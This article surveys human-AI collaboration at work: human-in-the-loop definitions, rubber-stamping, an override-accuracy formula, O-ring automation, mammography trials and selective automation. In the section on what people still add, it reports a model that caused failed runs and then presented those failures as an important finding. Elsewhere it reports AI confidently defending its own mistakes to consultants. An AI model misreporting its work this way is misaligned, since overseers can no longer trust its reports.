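# Human-AI collaboration at work and the limits of keeping a human in the loop

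## What "human in the loop" means, and when a machine's verdict is final

"Human in the loop" is an engineering phrase that employers, lawmakers and technology companies now apply to work with artificial intelligence (AI). It means that a machine prepares a decision and a person must make or approve it before it takes effect. The arrangement matters most when the decision is about someone, such as a patient, job applicant, claimant or customer. Supporters expect it to combine the speed of software with human judgement. Whether it does depends on what the person in the loop can change and how often those changes are right.

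The German insurer Allianz keeps a human in the loop when it handles claims of up to 500 Australian dollars for food that spoils when a storm in Australia cuts the power. Since July 2025, a system called Project Nemo has prepared these claims. Allianz's *How Agentic AI Is Transforming Insurance Claims Processing* describes seven AI agents (programs that each carry out one task). One plans the steps, one handles data security, and others check the customer's cover, match the claim to a weather event, look for signs of fraud and work out the payment. The last agent writes a summary. The agents finish in less than five minutes, and a claims professional then reads the summary and makes the payment decision.

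### In, on and out of the loop

The assessor in Project Nemo is in the loop, because no money moves without her decision. If Allianz changed one setting so that the system paid each claim after ten minutes unless she stopped it, she would be on the loop, though she might still sit at the same screen and read the same summaries. A human on the loop watches and can step in while the machine acts by itself. If nobody watched the claims, people would be out of the loop, which *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) describes, for software agents, as the agent acting alone with occasional guidance.

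In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) test the distinction by asking whether the process would still produce a decision without the person. If it wouldn't, the person is in the loop. If it would, the person is at most on the loop, able to redirect the process. By this test, someone whose signature is required is in the loop, however routinely she signs. One person can also hold several positions at once. If a car needs the driver's consent to change lanes but picks its own route, the driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route.

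Companies do not keep to these distinctions. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* uses "human-in-the-loop" to mean that designated people monitor the AI and can intervene or correct outcomes, which is the definition of a human on the loop. It reports that in 2025 Allianz processed 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims with no human step, and sent claims to staff when the system was uncertain. It mentions only that potential rejections go to experienced handlers for food spoilage claims in Australia, whereas the account of Project Nemo says that a professional decides every payment. Any of these arrangements might serve customers well, but a customer who knows only the phrase "human in the loop" cannot tell which one she is getting.

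### How widely people hold the ideal

Maria Janssen, an executive at Allianz Services, calls the human in the loop "a core principle across all our AI applications". Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* collected similar assurances in 2025 from Salesforce, Docusign, Goldman Sachs and other companies, but noted that who these humans are and where they fit was still an open question. The idea goes back at least to 1979, when IBM wrote in a training manual that a computer "can never be held accountable" and therefore "must never make a management decision" (quoted in Bonderud, 2025, *AI decision-making*).

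In interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), nearly all practitioners agreed that a human in the loop is the present default, and many expected a move to a human on the loop. One, speaking of the energy industry, predicted that firms would "incrementally release the human" as they grew more confident in a system.

The public is less willing to give AI the final say. For *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac University asked 1,397 American adults in March whom they would rely on to read medical scans if an AI tool were proven more accurate than a human. Some 81% chose a combination of AI and a human, 14% a human alone and 3% the AI alone. The question did not include the combination's accuracy, and many respondents may have assumed that adding a person could only help. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*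 reports a survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final call unsupervised on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. Support for collaboration was weaker than this strong support for human decisions, since between 45% and 54% wanted no AI in those decisions at all and only 34% would accept it as an assistant in hiring.

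Some researchers think the phrase "human in the loop" does harm. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) say that a typical definition, human input "at some level", is so vague "as to be practically meaningless". They trace the loop to remote-controlled machinery, where signals run from sensors to a controller and instructions run back to the motors. A loan decision has no such return path, so the metaphor doesn't explain who checks what, and sellers can use it to suggest safety without showing any. The criticism is fair when the phrase is used alone, but weaker when a company states which step cannot happen without a person and what that person may change. Baum and Laux's test requires the first of these.

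### Three ways a verdict becomes final

A person's place in the process does not determine what they may change, so a machine's verdict can be final even with a human in the loop. This can happen because the rules allow no review, because reviewers do not overturn the verdict in practice, or because nobody can check it better than the machine can.

Australia has planned a system in which officials would not be allowed to change a computer-generated budget for disability support. The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for the support of about 750,000 disabled people. Lyons (2025), in *NDIS plans will be computer-generated, with human involvement dramatically cut*, reported on a briefing for the agency's staff. An assessor would interview the disabled person and enter the answers into a computer program called I-CAN, which would produce a budget for an official to sign off. The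 official could reject the assessment and ask for another, but could not alter the amount. A director told staff that the budget is "not a recommendation". Managers also relayed legal advice that the appeal tribunal, which can now amend a plan itself, would only be able to order a new assessment. Losing that power would matter a great deal if the recent past is a guide, because people brought 7,132 new cases against the agency in the year to June 2025, and the decision changed in 73% of them.

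A spokesperson for the agency denied that this is an automated system, since trained assessors would conduct the assessments. Both descriptions can be true, because there is a human in the loop by Baum and Laux's test (people supply the inputs and a person signs), but no human sets the amount. Parliament passed a law reforming the scheme on 19 August 2026, and the NDIS (2026) says changes will come in over time. The tool was still a plan in September, when *I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task?* (Weisenberger, 2026) reported a researcher's submission to the Senate that disputed its validation.

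A machine's verdict can become final in practice even when no rule makes it so. Safahi (2026), in *A Human in the Loop Is Not in Charge*, recalls years of watching people review suspect payments. They read the first case of the morning carefully and glanced at the fortieth, and by the hundredth they clicked by reflex, because they had learned that the system was nearly always right or harmlessly wrong. They also had reasons not to stop a payment, since managers measured the queue on throughput, every hold brought a complaint, and nobody thanked them for preventing a loss. This is one practitioner's memory, without counts, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same decline. It says that approval of each decision is the strongest form of control and "degrades into rubber-stamping under throughput".

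This condition is hard to recognise from outside. A reviewer who overturns one verdict in a hundred may be inattentive, or the machine may be wrong only that often. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) therefore proposes that oversight rules require a demonstrated ability to override the system. Colorado is moving in a similar direction for hiring. From January 2027, the state will presume that an AI score influenced a decision if the employer reviewed the score, unless the employer shows otherwise (Staney, *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, 2026).

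In the remaining case, an alert reviewer with full power to overturn the machine's verdict has no good reason to do so. Suppose a machine reads scans correctly 95% of the time and a radiologist 80%, that each scan has two possible readings, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 23 of every 100 scans, and the machine will be right on 19 of those and the radiologist on 4. If she has only the scan to go on, she cannot tell the 4 from the 19, and if she trusts herself every time, accuracy falls to 80%. Adding a second radiologist of equal skill, whose errors are also independent, hardly helps. When both radiologists disagree with the machine, it is still right slightly more often than they are, on 3.8 of every 100 scans against 3.2. A later biopsy may expose the machine's five errors, but the radiologists cannot reliably find them from the scans. Unlike problems that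 a legislature can fix by rewriting a rule or a manager by shortening a queue, this one can be helped only by new information, such as something in the patient's history that the machine never received.

### Augmentation and complementarity

Two terms distinguish whether a machine helps a person from whether the person can add anything to a stronger machine. Augmentation means that the person with AI does better than the person alone. Complementarity, which some studies call synergy, means that the person with AI does better than either does alone. If an assessor decides 70 of 100 claims correctly by herself, and 80 with a program that would get 90 right on its own, the program has augmented her work, but there is no complementarity. An employer who cares only about correct decisions would do better to use the program alone.

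Claims about augmentation therefore cannot settle whether to keep a person in the loop. Some describe only how people use AI. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that 57% of AI use leaned towards augmentation and 43% towards automation, but these figures do not show whether the joint work was better. Complementarity is a harder standard because it requires the pair to outperform both the person and the AI working alone. Human-AI pairs often fail to meet it. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which pairs did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

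### The override condition

A little algebra shows what a reviewer must achieve to improve on the machine. Let *a* be the probability that the machine is right. Let *h* be the reviewer's catch rate, the share of the machine's errors that she corrects, and *r* her false-override rate, the share of its correct answers that she changes to wrong ones. Of the cases the machine gets right, she leaves a fraction 1 − *r* alone, which contributes *a*(1 − *r*). Of the cases it gets wrong, she repairs a fraction *h*, which contributes (1 − *a*)*h*. Together:

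joint accuracy = *a* + (1 − *a*)*h* − *a*·*r*

The machine's accuracy on its own is *a*, so review helps only if the reviewer corrects more answers than she spoils, that is, if (1 − *a*)*h* is greater than *a*·*r*.

A machine judges 100 claims and gets 90 right. A reviewer with *h* = 0.5 corrects 5 of its 10 errors, but if *r* = 0.1, she also wrongly changes 9 of the 90 correct verdicts. Together they get 86 right, four fewer than the machine alone. Rearranging the condition gives *a* < *h*/(*h* + *r*), so this reviewer improves the results if the machine is right less than about 83% of the time and worsens them if it is right more often.

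As machines improve, the room for error shrinks quickly:

| Machine alone | Most that review can add if *h* = 0.5 | *r* must stay below, if *h* = 0.5 | *r* must stay below, if *h* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% right | 5 points | 5.6% | 11.1% |
| 95% right | 2.5 points | 2.6% | 5.3% |
| 99% right | 0.5 points | 0.5% | 1.0% |

These numbers are illustrative, and real reviewers do not have fixed rates. They may grow less attentive as the machine improves, and the remaining errors may be harder to see. The formula also counts all mistakes equally. If leaving a machine error in place does ten times the harm of a false override, each catch counts ten times as much, and review is much more likely to be worthwhile. Finally, *a* is the machine's accuracy on the cases the reviewer sees. If an insurer sends its staff only the doubtful claims, the machine will be much less accurate on those claims, and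 the same reviewer may improve the results.

A person who rejects a machine's wrong answer may also fail to find the right one. In an experiment in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants who rejected the model's wrong suggestion on questions where it had low confidence gave the right answer only 28.9% of the time.

False overrides can be frequent. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) covers ten datasets in which people chose an answer before seeing the AI's. The AI was right 77% of the time. In 21% of all cases, the AI was right and the person had first chosen a different answer, and people switched to the AI's answer in only 34% of those cases. They therefore kept a wrong answer when the AI was right in about 14% of all cases, which puts *r* near 18%. To offset those mistakes, they would have had to correct about 60% of the AI's errors. People rejected wrong advice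 80% of the time when it contradicted their first choice, but that figure overstates *h* because it excludes cases where they had first made the same error as the AI. An employer can measure both rates by adding cases with known answers to the queue. *READY or Not* likewise treats the success of human review as something to measure or to state openly as an assumption.

Advocates of three approaches to human-AI work respond differently to the override condition. Those who favor partnership think good tools and training can raise *h* and lower *r* until a person and a machine working on the same case do better than either alone. Those who favor dividing the cases would let the machine decide the ones where human review does more harm than good, and keep people involved in the rest. Those who favor a human final word believe that anyone subject to a serious decision has a right to have a human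 make it, even when the machine alone would be right more often.

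## The case for people and AI working as partners

At work, a person and a program often answer different questions within one decision. A program can estimate how likely an insurance claim is to be fraudulent, while the assessor decides how much fraud the insurer should tolerate to avoid insulting honest customers. Advocates of partnership often object to treating the person as a reviewer of the program's answers, as in the override condition, where both answer the same question and one may correct the other. If the assessor and the program contribute different things, a better program need not make the assessor less useful and may make her more useful.

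### Prediction and judgment

In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb treat recent AI as a fall in the cost of prediction, which they define as estimating facts the decision-maker does not know. A decision also needs judgment about how much each possible outcome matters, and people supply that judgment wherever nobody can write the goal as code.

More precise predictions can make human judgment more valuable. Suppose surgeons know only that 30% of patients with a certain kind of lump have cancer. One surgeon thinks a missed cancer is 3 times as bad as a needless operation, and another thinks it is 30 times as bad. The first should operate if the chance of cancer is above 25%, and the second if it is above about 3%, so both operate on everyone despite their disagreement. If a program then estimates each patient's own probability, the surgeons will disagree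 about whether to operate on patients between about 3% and 25%. For those patients, it becomes worth finding out how the patient herself weighs the two mistakes.

Agrawal and colleagues find that better prediction replaces human judgment about hidden opportunities but complements judgment about hidden costs. A lender that predicts defaults badly will refuse most risky applicants, so an employee who can spot a promising business behind a poor credit record turns many refusals into good loans. Once prediction improves, the lender approves more of these applicants itself, leaving her fewer to rescue. A colleague who notices hidden costs becomes more valuable because there are more approvals to check. Agrawal and colleagues also show that people will delegate some decisions to machines even when human input would improve them, which can be sensible if attention is scarce.

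The argument depends on judgment remaining hard to code. A program with records of thousands of patients' choices might predict what the next patient would choose, which would turn part of the surgeon's judgment into prediction.

### Tools that extend people

In his 2022 essay *The Turing Trap*, the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson warned against making the imitation of humans the main goal of AI. He argued that workers lose bargaining power to a machine's owner when it can replace them, but remain indispensable when it lets them do something new. He also thought imitation was the less ambitious goal, because automating every task of the ancient Greeks would have given them plenty of leisure and pottery but no vaccines or aeroplanes. He blamed the pull towards imitation partly on the United States taxing labour more heavily than capital.

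In a 2024 essay, *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild the Middle Class*, the MIT labour economist David Autor argued that AI could help people with a foundation of training do work now reserved for an elite. His example was nurse practitioners, who diagnose and prescribe in cases that once required a doctor. Autor hoped for this outcome but said it would depend on how people design and use the technology. The change would probably lower the premium that doctors and lawyers earn, which he counted as a benefit to everyone who pays for their services.

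Neither argument shows that the person will remain necessary. A program good enough to guide a nurse through a doctor's task may soon do the task without her. Brynjolfsson could reply that this is why the choice of what to build matters, but a single employer can't make that choice for the whole industry, and the same general-purpose model can often be used either to assist workers or to replace them.

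### The O-ring model

*Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes a 2015 passage in which Autor explains why automating part of a job can help the person who does the rest. Most work needs several inputs, and improving one tends to raise the value of the others because they are still needed. Autor took the idea from the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, which describes production in which one failed step ruins the product. The model is named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*.

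Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply the model to a worker's job. The job consists of *n* tasks, and their qualities multiply:

output = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

The worker has a fixed amount of time to divide among her tasks. When a machine takes over one of them, it does that task at a given quality, and the worker spends the freed time on the others. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism, and it means automation can also improve the tasks she still does herself.

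Suppose an insurance assessor has six hours to investigate a complicated claim, calculate the payment and explain the decision to the customer. Perfect work on all three tasks is worth $1,000 to the insurer. If she spends two hours on each task, the quality of each is 0.6. If she spends three hours on a task, its quality is 0.8, and if she spends all six, it is 0.95. The AI works at a quality of 0.9 on any task it can do, and costs almost nothing to run.

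| Tasks the machine can do | Output with the assessor | Output without her | Most she can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $216 | $0 | $216 |
| One | $576 | $0 | $576 |
| Two | $770 | $0 | $770 |
| All three | $770 | $729 | $41 |

In the first row, the output is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 of $1,000. In the third, the machine does two tasks at 0.9 and the assessor does the last at 0.95. Automation has by then more than tripled what she adds, because the claim would go unfinished without her. Once the machine can also do the last task, though slightly less well than she does, the insurer can get $729 of work without her and has no reason to pay her more than $41. If the machine matches her 0.95 on that task, she adds nothing.

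Gans and Goldfarb conclude that indices of exposure to AI can be a poor guide to job losses. Many of these indices measure the share of a job's tasks that a machine could do. They would rate the assessor's job as two-thirds exposed in the third row, just when she is most valuable. Gans and Goldfarb also find that employers may have to automate several tasks together or none at all. Suppose that three hours on a task raised the assessor's quality only to 0.65, because she did her best work when she had a whole day for one task. Then automating one task would add $164 and automating two would add $554. If each machine cost $200, the insurer would lose money by buying one but gain by buying two.

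The model shows that labour income can rise under partial automation, but it may not, since the employer may keep the gain or need fewer assessors. *O-Ring Automation*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, treats the paper as a further sign that "the share of labor is unlikely to collapse". That is a stronger claim than the abstract's, because a worker's income can rise while her share of a much larger output falls, and because the result applies to jobs in which some human task remains.

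Models of the whole economy have a similar turning point. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), the first wave of automation benefits labour almost exclusively, because workers are scarce and machines take over some of what they had to do. As automation continues, total wages reach a ceiling and then decline. Output keeps growing, but the returns to capital grow faster, partly at the expense of wages. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) describes two opposing effects at the end of this process. Labour income falls as fewer tasks need a person, but it is supported by AI's help with the remaining tasks and by a more productive economy. In the version of the model where machines displace most labour, labour income collapses if the first effect is stronger.

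### The Swedish mammography trial

Some of the best evidence that people work better with AI comes from breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a Swedish trial called MASAI randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every scan without AI. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

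The program first sorted the scans by risk. Those with a low or intermediate risk went to one radiologist, and those with a high risk went to two, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The program also helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the scans went to a single reader. This cut the trial's reading workload by 44%.

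Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. The rest were interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer (its specificity), so the gain did not come from more false alarms. This is a very good result for a public service short of radiologists.

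The size of the benefit to the women is less certain. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, presents the figures from the trial's separate analyses together. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women (6.4 instead of 5.0), but interval cancers fell only from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the additional cancers may have been slow-growing ones that would have been found years later, and some might never have caused harm. Sánchez notes that the trial measured neither deaths from breast cancer nor overdiagnosis.

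MASAI shows augmentation but cannot show complementarity, because no group of women had their scans read by the AI alone. It also doesn't separate the effect of the sorting from the effect of the help with detection. The sorting is a form of routing, so people who favor dividing cases between humans and machines can also cite the trial as evidence.

Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, did test the AI alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, while the AI alone found 2% fewer, a difference small enough to count as non-inferior. The radiologist with AI found about 6% more than the AI alone. This is encouraging for partnership, but adding a second reader who can flag more scans will nearly always increase the number of cancers found. To establish complementarity, a study would also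 have to count the healthy women each arrangement called back.

### Gains for less experienced staff

The classic workplace evidence for Autor's hope dates from well before current models. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,179 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in 2020 and 2021. The assistant suggested replies, which the agents could use or ignore. They reported that agents with the tool resolved 14% more issues per hour on average. New and less skilled agents gained 34%, and the most experienced gained almost nothing. The assistant had learned from past conversations what the best agents did, and its suggestions passed some of this on to beginners.

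Later findings were less encouraging for beginners. A field experiment with small-business owners in Kenya found that an AI adviser helped those who were already doing well and hurt those who were struggling, with no clear effect on average. In 2025 Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, including customer service, relative to less exposed ones. The data do not prove that AI caused the fall, but the fall is compatible with the earlier finding about customer service, because a tool that makes each beginner more productive may also let an employer hire fewer of them.

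### What people still add

A partnership argument from 2023 may no longer hold for the models of late 2026, so it matters what people can still do better. The research group Epoch AI has tested this on its own work. In the first round, in October, it gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by the standard they apply to employees. The leading models met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*), and none of their work would have passed without revision.

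The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgment. In a pilot experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set the length limit on other models' output too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A person who understood the purpose of the experiment would have had a good chance of noticing the mistake. But Epoch had to drop one task, making a basic chart, because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first attempt. Staff now partly automate that step.

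In a second round in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) again found that none of six models met the employee standard. However, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, compared with 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data center. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason not to leave the checking to them. If the two rounds are comparable, though, the best score rose by 17 points within a month. The evidence comes from one organisation and a small set of tasks, and its staff graded work they know how to do themselves.

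AI agents are also weak at paid freelance work but improving rapidly. In the Remote Labor Index, human evaluators judge whether a client would accept an AI's work on projects such as architecture, animation and web apps. The best agent completed 2.5% of projects to that standard when the index came out. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that even a high score on such tests would not mean AI could do a whole profession, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained.

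Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. A human reviewer has little to add when a computer can verify the answer and more to add when the task is open-ended, although on open-ended tasks it is also harder to establish that her verdict is better than the machine's.

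Kapoor and two colleagues expect AI to transform society and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how fast that transformation happens. This puts them between people who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle and people who treat existing professions and institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. The researchers would ask how to make testing faster, and they criticise resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Their view gives people a large role in the transition, but it does not support keeping someone in a job merely because she has always done it.

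### Three working styles

Even if people have something to add, they may not add it. In *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (2026), Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues gave 244 consultants the same business problem and access to GPT-4. Each had to recommend one of a company's brands and write a memo to its chief executive. Nobody told them how to work with the AI. The researchers analysed nearly 5,000 exchanges and found three styles of working with it, all of which an employer could describe as having a human in the loop.

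The researchers classed about 60% of the consultants as cyborgs. They worked with the AI at every step, split the problem into parts, challenged its answers and asked it to check itself. Another 14% were centaurs, who used the AI for selected subtasks, such as learning about a method, and kept control of the analysis. The remaining 27% were self-automators, who gave the AI the data and instructions and accepted its output with few or no changes.

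The centaurs recommended the right brand most often. The cyborgs' memos were just as persuasive, but the AI sometimes convinced them of a wrong answer. When they asked it to check its work, it confidently justified its mistake, and some of them believed it. The cyborgs interacted with the AI the most, so their errors cast doubt on the idea that more interaction makes a better partnership. The centaurs also deepened their knowledge of the business, while the cyborgs learned how to work with AI and the self-automators did neither.

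The consultants chose their own styles, so the comparison does not prove that working like a centaur makes people more accurate. Better analysts may have been more inclined to keep control. GPT-4 is also an old model, and the article gives no score for GPT-4 alone. A stronger model might reverse the ranking, since a self-automator who accepts everything does exactly as well as the machine. The study does show that an instruction to keep a human in the loop barely constrains how that person works. More than a quarter of these highly trained professionals delegated nearly everything, although they knew that someone would evaluate their performance.

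### When its supporters expect partnership to work

In the economists' models, a person and AI work as partners only if the person supplies judgment that nobody has managed to code, or performs an essential task better than the machine can. Her employer must also let her spend the time AI saves her on that task. If the employer instead gives the assessor three times as many claims, the focus mechanism doesn't operate.

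Candelon and colleagues also recommend the centaur's style for high-stakes decisions that require accuracy, the cyborg's for exploring ideas, and full delegation only for routine tasks from which staff don't need to learn. To enforce this, an employer would have to examine the exchanges between staff and the machine, because counting how often staff accept its output would not distinguish a cyborg who accepted the tenth version from a self-automator who accepted the first.

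People also have to keep the skills that make them worth consulting. Sánchez cites a colonoscopy study in which, after doctors began using AI routinely, their detection rate for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% in procedures done without it. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, urge caution about this result because the study covered only 19 doctors, and the patients seen before and after the change differed in ways that affect detection.

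Because human-AI pairs so often perform worse than the stronger partner alone, Margondai and colleagues conclude that employers must redesign the human role so that people spend less time producing work and more time specifying what the machine should do and verifying the results. They find that this shift is so far clearer in experiments than in employment data. It would also take up expensive human time and rely heavily on verification. A person can verify work only if she can tell good from bad, and in open-ended work, where she has the most to offer, her employer often has no correct answers to test her against.

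## The case for dividing cases between people and machines

When people can't tell a stronger machine's good answers from its bad ones, some researchers propose giving people different cases instead of having them check the machine's answers. The best-developed version is selective automation, in which the machine handles the cases where it is confident and a routing rule sends the rest to people. With selective automation, an employer applies the override condition to each kind of case instead of to the whole queue.

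### Clinical and statistical prediction

People suspected that a formula could decide better than a professional long before AI. In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study of 3,000 offenders by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. For each offender he counted how many of 21 facts, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, favoured success on parole. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at identifying who would succeed but much worse at identifying who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

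The American psychologist Paul Meehl gathered about 20 such comparisons in a book in 1954. He called it clinical prediction when a person weighs the facts in their head, perhaps after meeting with colleagues, and statistical prediction when a fixed rule, such as an equation or a table, combines them. The statistical method did at least as well in every comparison. Four decades later, Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, reported on 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour. The formula was more accurate in 64 studies, the professionals were more accurate in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. A difference in accuracy counted only if it was at least about as large as the difference between 50% and 60% correct.

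The professionals usually had more information than the formula used. In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted new students' grades from test scores, school records, a long questionnaire and an interview. An equation using only an aptitude score and school grades was as accurate as the counsellors for women and more accurate for men. *Clinical versus statistical prediction*, a later review of Meehl's work, says his conclusion "has stood up extremely well".

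Many professionals said that they used both equations and their own judgment, and that the two complemented each other. Grove and Meehl answered that the two often give conflicting predictions. If an equation predicts that an applicant will do well in dental school and the dean's committee predicts that he will do badly, the school can't both admit and reject him. A hospital or an insurer that says its staff and its AI work together also needs a rule for cases where they disagree.

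Meehl's tradition leaves people a role as observers. A scale from 1941 added up 30 ratings, many of them psychiatrists' own impressions, to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Among patients who went into remission, the scale had predicted the outcome correctly for 90%, compared with 52% for the psychiatrists' overall judgement. The psychiatrists had made useful observations, but a simple sum combined those observations better than the psychiatrists did.

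An employer cannot use these studies to decide which cases to give to people. Grove and Meehl looked for areas where professionals did better than formulas, but the eight exceptions they found had nothing obvious in common. If such exceptions followed no recognisable pattern in any kind of work, the best division would give every case to the machine. To justify giving people some cases, an employer needs a way to recognise in advance where they will do better than the machine.

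### Separate roles in radiology

In July 2025 Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard and Eric Topol of Scripps Research argued in an editorial in *Radiology* that AI and radiologists should take separate roles. The Radiological Society of North America summarised the editorial in a press release, *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025). They thought AI assistance had fallen short of expectations because, in Rajpurkar's words, "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves." He told Radiology Today that radiologists sometimes defer too much to AI's suggestions and sometimes discount valid ones, a mistake called automation neglect. The editorial therefore recommends dividing the workflow instead of "merging efforts into a single, integrated process", as quoted in Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider 'division of labor'*.

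Two of the editorial's three models divide the steps of a case. The AI can collect the patient's history before the radiologist reads the scan, or draft the report afterwards. The third, case allocation, divides the patients. An AI might clear normal scans by itself and send only abnormal ones to a radiologist. In its summary of the editorial, Kent Hospitals mentions ChestLink, a program that already reports normal chest X-rays in Europe without a radiologist.

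Rajpurkar had also worked on a radiology experiment in 2023. Its abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), recommends giving each case to a human or to the AI, but rarely to both, unless radiologists can correct their mistakes in using AI advice.

There is still little direct evidence for dividing cases between people and machines. Kent Hospitals cites the Swedish MASAI trial, but at least one radiologist read every scan in that trial, so it tested a way to ration radiologists' attention rather than do without them. Big Medium's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* notes that only three of the more than 100 experiments in the meta-analysis of human-AI pairs split tasks between the two. The poor average result for pairs is therefore evidence against sharing a case, but little evidence about how well dividing cases would work. Rajpurkar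 and Topol call for pilot programmes that measure accuracy and patient outcomes. They also want a certification process for medical AI, which Kent Hospitals reports would start a system on limited duties and extend them as it proved safe.

### The V(x) rule

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) presents a method for deciding which cases should go to people and which to machines. The method is simplest to apply when a case has two possible answers, such as whether a statement is true or false.

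For each statement the machine gives a probability *x* that it is true. The probabilities have to be calibrated, which means that of all the statements with an *x* of 0.7, 70% really are true. If the machine decides alone, it picks the likelier answer, so its chance of being right is *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. Mathematicians write this as max(*x*, 1 − *x*). The other quantity is *V*(*x*), the probability that a person classifies the statement correctly after seeing *x*. The rule is then:

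automate the case if max(*x*, 1 − *x*) > *V*(*x*); otherwise send it to a person

If *x* is 0.9 for each of 100 statements, the machine calls them all true and gets 90 right, so a person should decide them only if she would get more than 90 right. If she got 85 right, for example, giving her the statements would add five errors. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, people were less accurate than the machine at every value of *x* above 0.69, so the machine should decide the statements in that range. At *x* = 0.81, the machine is right 81% of the time, while people were right about 79% of the time.

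When *x* is 0.5, the machine's answers are no better than chance, so it will be right on about 50 of 100 such statements. People who saw that 0.5 were right 62% of the time, since they could look things up and knew some of the answers. Sending these 100 statements to people therefore gains about 12 correct answers.

*V*(*x*) is the joint accuracy from the override condition, measured separately at each level of the machine's confidence. It depends on people's skill, effort and biases, but an employer only needs to know how often staff are right at each value of *x*. An ideal reasoner who saw *x* would never do worse than the machine, because she could copy its answer whenever she had nothing to add. Selective automation can therefore improve on showing people the machine's probability only if those people sometimes depart from it when they shouldn't.

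From *V*(*x*), Agarwal and colleagues can calculate the results of arrangements that nobody has tried. The accuracy of the best division is the average, over all cases, of the larger of *V*(*x*) and the machine's own chance of being right. These calculations assume that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability she sees, not on the wording of the advice or the mix of cases behind the number. For example, a person who sees 0.7 must do equally well whether all the statements behind it had an *x* of 0.7 or half had 0.5 and half 0.9.

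### The fact-checking experiment

In July 2024, Agarwal and colleagues recruited 1,501 American adults through Prolific, a website for research participants. Each judged 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia, about 65% of which were true. Participants could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance of winning $20. They saw an estimate of the probability that a statement was true from OpenAI's GPT-4o, then a leading model. GPT-4o had no web access.

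Participants got 73.5% of the statements right, and GPT-4o alone would have got 73.3%. Although these averages are nearly equal, people did better than the machine when *x* was between 0.33 and 0.69 and worse outside that range. Agarwal and colleagues predicted that giving each side the cases it was better at would raise accuracy to 75.1%.

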